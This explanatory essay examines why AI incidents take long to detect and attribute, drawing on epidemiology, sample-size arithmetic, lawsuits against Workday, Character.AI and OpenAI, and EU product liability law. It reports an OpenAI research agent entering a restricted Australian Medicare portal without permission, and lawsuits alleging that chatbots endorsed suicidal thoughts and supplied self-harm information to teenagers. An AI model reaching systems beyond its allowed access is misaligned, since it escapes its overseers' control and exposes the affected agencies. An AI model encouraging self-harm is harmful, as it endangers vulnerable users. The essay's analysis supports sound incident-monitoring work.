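# Why incidents involving AI systems may take longer to detect and attribute

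## What detection, attribution and delay mean for an AI incident

An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a driverless car might hit a pedestrian, a lender's scoring model might turn down people it should have accepted, or an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line) might enter a computer without permission. Some incidents reach the news within hours. Others go unnoticed for weeks or months, and it takes even longer to establish which system was involved and why. Do AI incidents come to light more slowly than other failures, such as data breaches or disease outbreaks, and if so, is AI the reason?

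How long an AI incident takes to detect and attribute depends a good deal on what counts as an incident, when the count starts, and what has to happen before it ends.

### Which events count as AI incidents

The field has no agreed definition of an AI incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) noted that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the main public collections of incident records largely follow one of two definitions, which treat near misses differently.

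*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have occurred. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same distinction to news reports.

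The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help to fill, uses a broader definition. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. For an event to count as near harm, the system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have stopped it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

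The choice of definition can move the start of an incident by months. Suppose a hospital installs a triage model in January that ranks some patients too low. In March, a nurse who happens to know one of these patients steps in just in time to prevent harm, but in May another patient is harmed. The hospital finds the fault in June. Under the OECD definition, the incident began in May and the hospital took one month to find it. Under the database's definition, a near-harm event occurred in March, so the delay is three months. The definition also determines which cases count towards an average. A near miss leaves no injured party to complain, so it presumably comes to light, if at all, through the operator's own records. Laws use even narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act.

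### Six dates, and the delays between them

Public health officials faced the same measurement problem earlier. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 public health events in five countries. For each event, officials set dates of emergence, detection and notification, and the researchers calculated each delay as the time between two of these dates. An event counted as detected on the day any source or system first recorded it.

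That rule needs adjusting for AI because many AI systems log their own activity, so a record of an incident may exist from the first second even if nobody reads it. It therefore makes sense to date the first recorded signal separately from the moment a person recognises what it means. Adding attribution and publication gives an AI incident six dates.

A case from 2026 illustrates detection, attribution and delay. In June, a research model belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) assembles most of the timeline from OpenAI's account and press reports. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's disclosure on 24 September.

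| Date | What happens | Medicare portal case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset (t₀) | The incident begins | 18 June |
| First recorded signal (t₁) | A trace enters some record, read or unread | Probably 18 June, in OpenAI's stored activity |
| Recognition (t₂) | Someone understands that an incident has taken place | Mid-August, at OpenAI |
| Attribution (t₃) | Someone establishes which AI system was at work and what it caused | Mid-August for the system; later for the full effects |
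| Notification (t₄) | Those affected, or the authorities, receive word | 10 September |
| Public record (t₅) | A news report, court filing or database entry appears | 24 September |

The *detection delay* is t₂ − t₀, the time from onset to recognition. The *attribution delay* is t₃ − t₂ and the *notification delay* is t₄ − t₂, both measured from recognition. The time to public record is t₅ − t₀. The six dates need not fall in numbered order, since a newspaper may print a story before the company tells anyone, and some of the events may never happen.

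The detection delay has two parts. During the first, t₁ − t₀, no trace of the incident exists, so closer attention to existing records would not have helped. The second, t₂ − t₁, runs from when a trace appears until someone understands it. If this part is long, the organisation may not have looked, or someone may have looked at a single record that gave no sign of harm on its own.

"It took three months" is ambiguous unless it is clear which delay is meant. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) puts the gap at nearly three months. The exact time from onset on 18 June to notification on 10 September (t₄ − t₀) is 84 days. This includes a detection delay of roughly 58 days, because OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and a notification delay of roughly 26 days. Treating all 84 days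 as the detection delay overstates it by almost half, while treating them as the notification delay makes it about three times its actual length. The time from onset to public disclosure was 98 days.

The date of recognition also depends on the party, so a date without a named party can mislead, as can a delay without its two end points. Staff at Services Australia, the agency OpenAI wrote to, checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September, so detection took the agency 85 days. Services Australia passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, which was a second notification with its own delay.

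Existing records often lack this precision. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them, so "end date" could mean the day the operator fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their proposed template asks reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to use the date of the event or of the first harm if they can establish it. Otherwise, editors may use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the date of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the article itself. When editors use the article's date, the recorded onset and publication fall on the same day, so the apparent delay is zero. Slow and obscure incidents seem the most likely to lack a known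 starting date, so this fallback probably hides the longest delays.

### Three questions of attribution

Detecting a harm and attributing it to AI are separate steps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must then recognise it as an AI failure, before anyone can record it as one, report it or enter it in a database. Many cases drop out at the recognition step. Attribution covers three questions, which different people may answer on different dates.

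**Was an AI system involved?** A person whose loan application fails learns of the refusal the day it arrives, but may not know whether a human or a model made the decision. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. The people affected feel the harm, but it is never recorded as an AI incident.

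**Which system was it, and who operated it?** An AI product usually has a provider, which supplies the system, and a deployer, which puts it to use. These can be different companies, and each may hold only part of the evidence. The version also matters, because the provider may have changed the model since the event. If a bank employee interrupts a voice-cloning scam at the counter, the bank recognises the fraud at once and may soon conclude that the voice was synthetic, but it may never learn which tool produced it. Under the AI Incident Database's guide, an editor can enter an incident without knowing the exact model, and should not infer the developer from corporate relationships.

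**Did the system cause this harm?** Atherton and McGregor propose a but-for test, under which a system is implicated in a specific harm unless that harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. This finding does not show that the system was the sole cause, that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law. A fuller causal account needs more evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), points out that public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered, whereas developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. Developers and deployers are therefore often best placed to determine causation, but they also often have the most to lose if their system is implicated.

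The Medicare case shows that the three questions can be answered at very different times. OpenAI was reading records of its own models, so it could tell that an AI was involved, and which one, almost as soon as it recognised the incident. It took longer to establish what the model had reached and with what effect. OpenAI said it had planned to finish investigating before fully briefing the agencies, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The unfinished attribution delayed the notification. Services Australia could answer none of the three questions until it received the email.

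### Why recent data understate the delay

Delays are also hard to measure because their length is known only once they end. Among recent incidents, today's data include those that surfaced quickly but not those that will take a long time to surface. Epidemiologists call this bias *right truncation*.

An average delay calculated only from incidents already discovered can be much too low. Suppose that AI incidents come in three equally common kinds, which take 30, 90 and 400 days to discover. The true mean delay is (30 + 90 + 400) / 3, or about 173 days. An observer who looks at a group of these incidents 180 days after they all began knows only of the 30-day and 90-day cases, and so calculates a mean of (30 + 90) / 2 = 60 days. That is about a third of the true figure, and the observer's count misses a third of the incidents. In symbols, where D is the delay and T the time since onset, the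 observer has calculated E[D | D ≤ T], the average over delays no longer than T, instead of E[D]. The estimate can also seem reliable because it stays at 60 days from day 90 to day 399.

Growth in the number of incidents causes a related distortion, even for an observer who collects every incident that surfaces. Suppose incidents double every 180 days. Among the cases discovered on a given day, those with a 400-day delay date from a time when incidents were only about a fifth as common, so they make up a small share of the day's discoveries. The mean delay among the day's discoveries is about 97 days, still far below 173.

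Such errors occur in real epidemics. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an early estimate of the mean incubation period of COVID-19 that was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with it. They report that the estimated mean delay can be up to 50% too low in a fast-growing epidemic with relatively long delays. They advise analysts to group cases by the date of the first event, follow them forward and correct for truncation. They also warn against correcting for both truncation and growth, which can make the estimate too high.

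Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They fit a distribution to the observed lags between incident and report, then raise the counts for recent months to allow for incidents not yet reported. The correction is sensible, but its accuracy depends on the observed lags. The researchers exclude lags of more than five years as invalid, and they use the lags observed so far to set the length of the correction window, which is four or six months depending on the type of incident. If the slowest cases have yet to surface, the window is too short. The correction also can't account for incidents that never come to light.

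Truncation makes AI incidents look quicker to surface than they are. In early December 2026, for example, an incident that began in June can show a delay of about six months at most. Truncation therefore doesn't weaken evidence of long delays, but it may undermine evidence of short delays in recent data. Comparing recent AI incidents with failures from a field that has had decades to find its slow cases is fair only if both are given the same time to surface.

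### The two views and what divides them

Some researchers attribute the delay to characteristics of AI itself. Harm may be spread so thinly over many people that no single case reveals it, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and a provider may change a model before anyone examines it. Others attribute the delay to missing monitoring, slow escalation and weak incentives to report, which are ordinary problems in computer security too. The two views are compatible. Sidhu and colleagues observe that providers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and they also identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap.

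The two sides disagree about whether delays are longer for AI incidents than for comparable failures, what causes the delays, and whether rules can shorten them. Whether rules can help depends partly on the cause. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can cut the notification delay, but it does little for an incident that nobody has recognised.

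## Diffuse causation as a reason for delay

Suppose an AI model makes a bad outcome slightly more common among the people it assesses. Most of those who suffer the outcome would have suffered it anyway, and nobody can identify the others. This is called diffuse causation, a term that also covers harm with many contributing causes, of which an AI system may be only one.

### Why no single party sees the pattern

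Workday, for example, sells a recruiting system with AI features that compare applications with job postings. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), a Workday witness in a lawsuit against the company said that employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applications end in rejection, so an applicant whom a flawed model has marked down gets the same email as nearly everyone else and has no particular reason to suspect the software.

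Employers see more than applicants do, but each sees only its own applicants. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If all of them used the recruiting system, they would average about 2,600 applications a month each. An employer of that size might notice that slightly fewer older applicants reached an interview one spring, but the drop could have several innocent explanations. The provider handles far more cases, but it often doesn't learn how they turned out. It may know that its model ranked someone low without knowing whether that person would have done the job well.

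Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem for AI systems in general. Signs of an incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that build on a model's outputs, and no single actor can see all of them. Deployers may be unable to monitor some of what users feed into a model, and logging more of it raises privacy concerns. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that they cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were failures in running services that a customer or engineer could notice. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some incidents with diffuse effects can be detected only through reports from the people affected. However, those people may be aware of nothing more than an ordinary disappointment, and so may not know there is an incident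 to report.

Recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one dislikes may do well with another. But a model shared by many employers can repeat the same small error at all of them. The total harm may then be large even though no employer's figures look odd.

### How many cases it takes to see a small rise

The delay that results from splitting up the data can be calculated. Let p₀ be the rate of a bad outcome without the AI system and p₁ the rate with it. To compare two groups of equal size, one with the system and one without, an analyst needs roughly this many people in each group:

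n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here α is the chance of a false alarm when the system makes no difference, and 1 − β, the power, is the chance of detecting a real difference. The z terms are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

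Suppose the system raises the rate of a bad outcome from 1.0% to 1.1%. Detecting that increase would require n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.010879) / 0.001², or about 163,000 people per group. A deployer with 5,000 cases a month in each group would need 33 months to collect that much data. Ten such deployers pooling their data would need a little over three months.

| Rise in the bad outcome | People needed per group | One deployer alone | Ten deployers pooling data |
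|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 33 months | 3.3 months |
| 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 8.5 months | 26 days |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 47 days | 5 days |
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 2 weeks | 1 to 2 days |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. If someone is counting bad outcomes, a system that doubles their rate should be detected within weeks. The argument from diffuse causation is therefore strongest for small effects, which can still cause great harm. Over 33 months, the deployer in the example would see about 163 extra bad outcomes among roughly 1,800 in total. If ten deployers each worked alone for that long, there would be more than 1,600 extra bad outcomes across all ten. If they pooled their data, they would have enough cases to detect the effect after about 163 extra bad outcomes between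 them.

Deployers working alone would also struggle to interpret an early warning. After 3.3 months, each has about a 14% chance of a statistically significant result, so one or two of the ten will probably get one. But if the system made no difference, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten got a false alarm. A deployer that can't see the other nine deployers' figures has little basis for deciding whether its own result reflects a real effect.

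Real conditions are often worse than the formula assumes. Many deployers start using a model on all their cases at once, which leaves no comparison group. They can instead compare the new rate with the old one. If they treat the old rate as exactly known, this takes about 80,000 cases, or eight months at 10,000 cases a month. But the comparison fails if the rate drifts by a tenth of a percentage point for some other reason, such as a change in the economy or in who applies. Outcomes also take time to appear. If a wrongly rejected patient falls ill a year later, that year is added to the time needed to collect cases.

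An analyst who knows which group is affected can detect the rise much sooner. If the whole rise falls on one tenth of the cases, where the rate doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%, and the rate for the rest stays the same, the overall rate is still 1.1%. An analyst who looks only at the overall rate still needs 33 months. An analyst who checks the affected tenth separately needs 2,300 people per group, which at 500 a month takes less than five months. Early detection therefore depends largely on whether the deployer records who belongs to the affected group and whether anyone thinks to check it.

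### The health-risk algorithm that ranked patients by cost

The best-documented case comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration.

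The researchers obtained records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. They compared patients who had the same score, using chronic illnesses and test results to measure how sick they were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the algorithm had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of patients it automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

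The bias arose because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and treated cost as a stand-in for need. At a given level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs a year than white patients, partly because they had less access to care. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and confirmed the result. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead reduced the measured bias by 84%.

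No patient could have discovered this alone, because a patient left out of the programme saw neither the score nor anyone else's medical record. To that extent, the case supports the argument from diffuse causation. But the effect was large enough to find in one hospital's records. The pattern was present in data from 2013, but the study did not appear until October 2019. Research and peer review explain part of the gap, but for much of the rest, the evidence was in records that nobody had compared in the right way. An earlier audit by race would have helped much more than pooling records across hospitals.

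### Certain in aggregate, unprovable for one person

Even when analysts establish that a system does harm, they may be unable to establish whom it harmed. The usual starting point is the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the rate among comparable people without the exposure. For a person who was exposed and suffered the outcome, the probability that the exposure caused it is:

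Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

In the earlier example, the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, so the relative risk is 1.1 and the probability of causation is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. Of every 100,000 people the system assesses, 1,100 suffer the bad outcome, and 1,000 of them would have suffered it anyway. The system harmed the other 100, but nobody can tell which people they are. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Without other evidence, meeting that standard requires a relative risk above 2, so all 1,100 people would lose if they sued, including the 100 the system harmed.

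The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The relative risk has to reflect the system's own effect. If a hospital uses the model mainly on sicker patients, the two groups differ for other reasons and the figure is wrong.
- The system must never protect anyone from the outcome. Suppose it harms 300 people and spares 200 who would otherwise have suffered. The net rise is still 100 cases, but the system caused 300 of the 1,100, or 27%.
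- The system must not bring forward harm that would have come later anyway. Greenland and Robins showed in *Conceptual problems in the definition and interpretation of attributable fractions* (1988) that the formula can understate the probability of causation when it does.
- The person has to resemble the average exposed person. A stored record showing that the model gave a particular applicant an unusually low score could raise the probability well above 9%.

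The last assumption matters a good deal for AI because many systems keep records of individual cases. A claimant who can obtain those records may not have to rely on averages.

### Two disputes over cause

Two groups of US lawsuits show how far courts have got with these questions. One group concerns small effects on a very large number of applicants, and the other concerns deaths and psychological harm that may have had many causes.

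Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday over its hiring software in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours (BIN 1230). The plaintiffs say the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that employers control whom they reject. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

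Disparate impact claims are well suited to diffuse harm because plaintiffs can begin with evidence about the group. In May 2025, Judge Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action because common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantaged them. The Mealey's article *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes her reasoning that a smaller effect in some units, or none, does not defeat the case, provided that statistics can prove the net effect of a single policy. In April, however, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment discrimination agency to stop relying on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That leaves private plaintiffs to do more of the work of assembling evidence across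 employers.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and Workday asked Lin to break it up. The court has yet to rule on the company's arguments, which Bot Mutiny summarises. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of these people. It says two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right about the data, nobody in the case can yet compare how often the tools marked down older and younger applicants.

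Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because with about one offer for every 13 applications, most applicants would report rejection or silence from either group, whether or not the features were biased. But employers without the features could serve as a comparison group, and an analyst who knew applicants' ages could compare success rates between the two groups.

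The hearing on whether the plaintiffs can proceed as a group is set for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. Some of that time has little to do with AI. In a January 2026 order, Lin (2026) criticised unexplained delays on the plaintiffs' side and questioned whether their lawyers meant to commit the resources needed to gather evidence. The parties also fought over which laws applied. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal over the age claims, according to the docket summary in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

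When a chatbot is suspected of contributing to self-harm, the victim is identifiable and stored conversations often show what the chatbot wrote. But suicide and mental illness usually have several causes, so even a disturbing conversation may not establish whether the person would have lived without it.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit, an early and prominent case, ended before a court could decide it. She sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot. In January 2026 she reached a settlement agreement with Character.AI and Google, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the terms (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen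 suicides*, 2026). Settlements may compensate families, but they leave no finding on causation for later cases to use.

The litigation against OpenAI is much larger. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and giving users information about self-harm. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in 2025. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company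 from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects.

In the Lebanese case, too, the harm was recognized before it was attributed. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son died in April 2026, and the family knew of the death at once but took longer to connect it with a chatbot. Focal News reports that Lebanese investigators began examining the boy's devices but, according to the family, gave them no information for three months. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group representing the family, announced the lawsuit in October, about six months after the death.

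State governments have avoided some of the causal problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits filed by eight state attorneys general on 14 October, which mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court can examine what a company told the public, and what it knew at the time, without first deciding what caused a particular death.

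Population data could in principle show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate, but only with very large samples. With a baseline of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the American rate, the formula above gives a sample of about 12 million users and 12 million comparable non-users, followed for a year, to detect a 10% rise. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI holds the usage records, public registries hold the death records, and linking them would raise serious privacy questions. People who turn to a chatbot in distress also differ from those who don't, so even a linked dataset would need careful adjustment.

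### The reply from medicine and public health

Drugs, pesticides and air pollution raise the same problems of small effects, scattered victims and many possible causes. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), for example, an American appeals court considered whether Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects. It held that the plaintiffs' statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, which would make it more than 50% likely that the drug had caused a given defect.

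Medicine has also had long delays. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, reached the American market in May 1999 and stayed there until its maker withdrew it in September 2004, even though the industry had mandatory trials and an established regulator. The deciding evidence came from a trial with 2,586 patients, reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler et al., 2005). Patients taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 1.92 times the rate of those taking a placebo. The corresponding probability of causation is 48%, so without further evidence a typical patient would have narrowly failed to prove in court that the drug caused the harm.

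Public health deals with such harms by collecting evidence from many places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses pesticides as a precedent, because they pass through complicated supply chains and can harm people far from where they are used. In the United States, farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, state governments and several federal agencies all contribute reports or share data. Wei and Heim also cite a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of collisions reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that other sources had also reported. A similar network for AI would take reports from users, employees, deployers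 and suppliers, because knowledge of AI incidents may also be scattered along the supply chain.

This reply is persuasive about the mathematics, which is the same for a painkiller and a scoring model, but less so about the records. A drug registry works because someone wrote down who took which drug and when. There may be no such record for a person scored by an algorithm. In the Workday case, the parties still disagree, almost four years in, about whether the software assessed most of the 15,000 people in the age collective. An AI registry would need a record of exposure, a record of outcomes and a lawful way to link the two. Companies and governments could create all three, which would reduce the extra difficulty, since much of it comes from missing records.

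Unlike a drug, an AI model can be tested on the same case twice with only one detail changed. For example, an auditor can give a hiring model two copies of a CV that differ only in graduation year and compare the scores. Because everything else stays the same, this paired test can reveal a small bias with far fewer cases than a comparison of different people, and before anyone is harmed. However, the auditor needs access to the model, and the test doesn't show what recruiters do with the scores. It may also miss failures too rare to reproduce.

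### The legal reply in Europe

Better data would help show that a system causes harm overall, but an injured person would still have to prove their own claim. Sunayana Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that this is especially hard with AI. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong, because the car's behaviour results from its inputs, training data, model architecture, training objective and any safety checks. A language model's own explanation doesn't solve this problem, because it can be convincing without matching how the model reached its answer.

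Rane proposes changing what each side has to prove. Courts would start from legal presumptions, for example that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut them by publishing full analyses of its model's behaviour, having independent parties test the model on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. This would give developers a reason to look for problems early, which Rane says they now lack, and the resulting evidence could shorten later disputes.

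The European Union takes a related approach in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Under the new directive, a company will have much less room to argue, as OpenAI does in California, that its chatbot is a service outside product liability law.

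Claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take account of trade secrets.
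- **Presumption of defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- **Presumption of causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
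- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that the claimant shows that what is missing is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumptions should help claimants most where one person has been seriously injured and the company holds the evidence. The chatbot cases fit that description, and the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as death and physical injury.

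The directive does much less for thinly spread harm. A claimant with a 9% probability of causation can hardly show that causation is likely, so the presumption for difficult cases would not apply. Discrimination alone does not count as damage under the directive, so a case like Mobley's would fall outside it. The directive also limits how long claimants have to sue, generally to three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a physical or psychological injury was slow to appear. A claimant can therefore run out of time before anyone detects the pattern.

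The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims for harms that product liability law leaves out, such as discrimination in recruitment. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Rejected job applicants in the EU can still use discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. When an employer uses an algorithm, those facts will often be comparisons with other applicants, which a single applicant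 rarely has.

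## Nondeterminism as a reason for delay

Some failures are obvious when they happen but don't recur when someone tries to reproduce them. Suppose a customer complains that a company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. An engineer types in the same question twenty times and gets a sensible answer each time. The failure may be rare, some detail of the original conversation may be missing, or the customer may have misremembered. The engineer can't tell which, and may reasonably close the complaint.

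An engineer who can trigger a failure at will can confirm it in minutes, change one thing at a time until it stops, and then check that a fix works. If the same input gives different outputs on different runs, each of these steps requires statistics. This mostly delays attribution, but it can also delay detection because testing can miss a rare failure.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the draw favours high scores:

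pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, with scores of 5 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the first has an 88% chance of being selected. That chance rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. At temperature zero, the software always selects the token with the highest score. A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because each new token depends on the text before it.

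A language model run at temperature zero should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Horace He gives an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

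Horace He showed that the main cause of nondeterminism is batching, though many engineers had blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the service is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. The other requests in the batch can affect which parts process a token.

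An agent's behavior can also vary because of things outside the model. A website may show a different page the next day, a command may time out, or another agent may have changed a shared file. Each result affects the agent's next step, so a run of several hundred steps has hundreds of chances to go differently.

An agent's behavior can vary between runs even when its environment does not. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran agents in a simulated retailer's back office that always responds identically to the same actions. When 124 first attempts ended in a clean failure, the researchers reran each task twice. Only 78 of the tasks met their criterion of at least two failures in three attempts, which suggests that more than a third of the initial failures did not recur in either rerun.

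### What it costs to remove the variation

To measure the effect of batching, Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

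He then switched to *batch-invariant* computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software.

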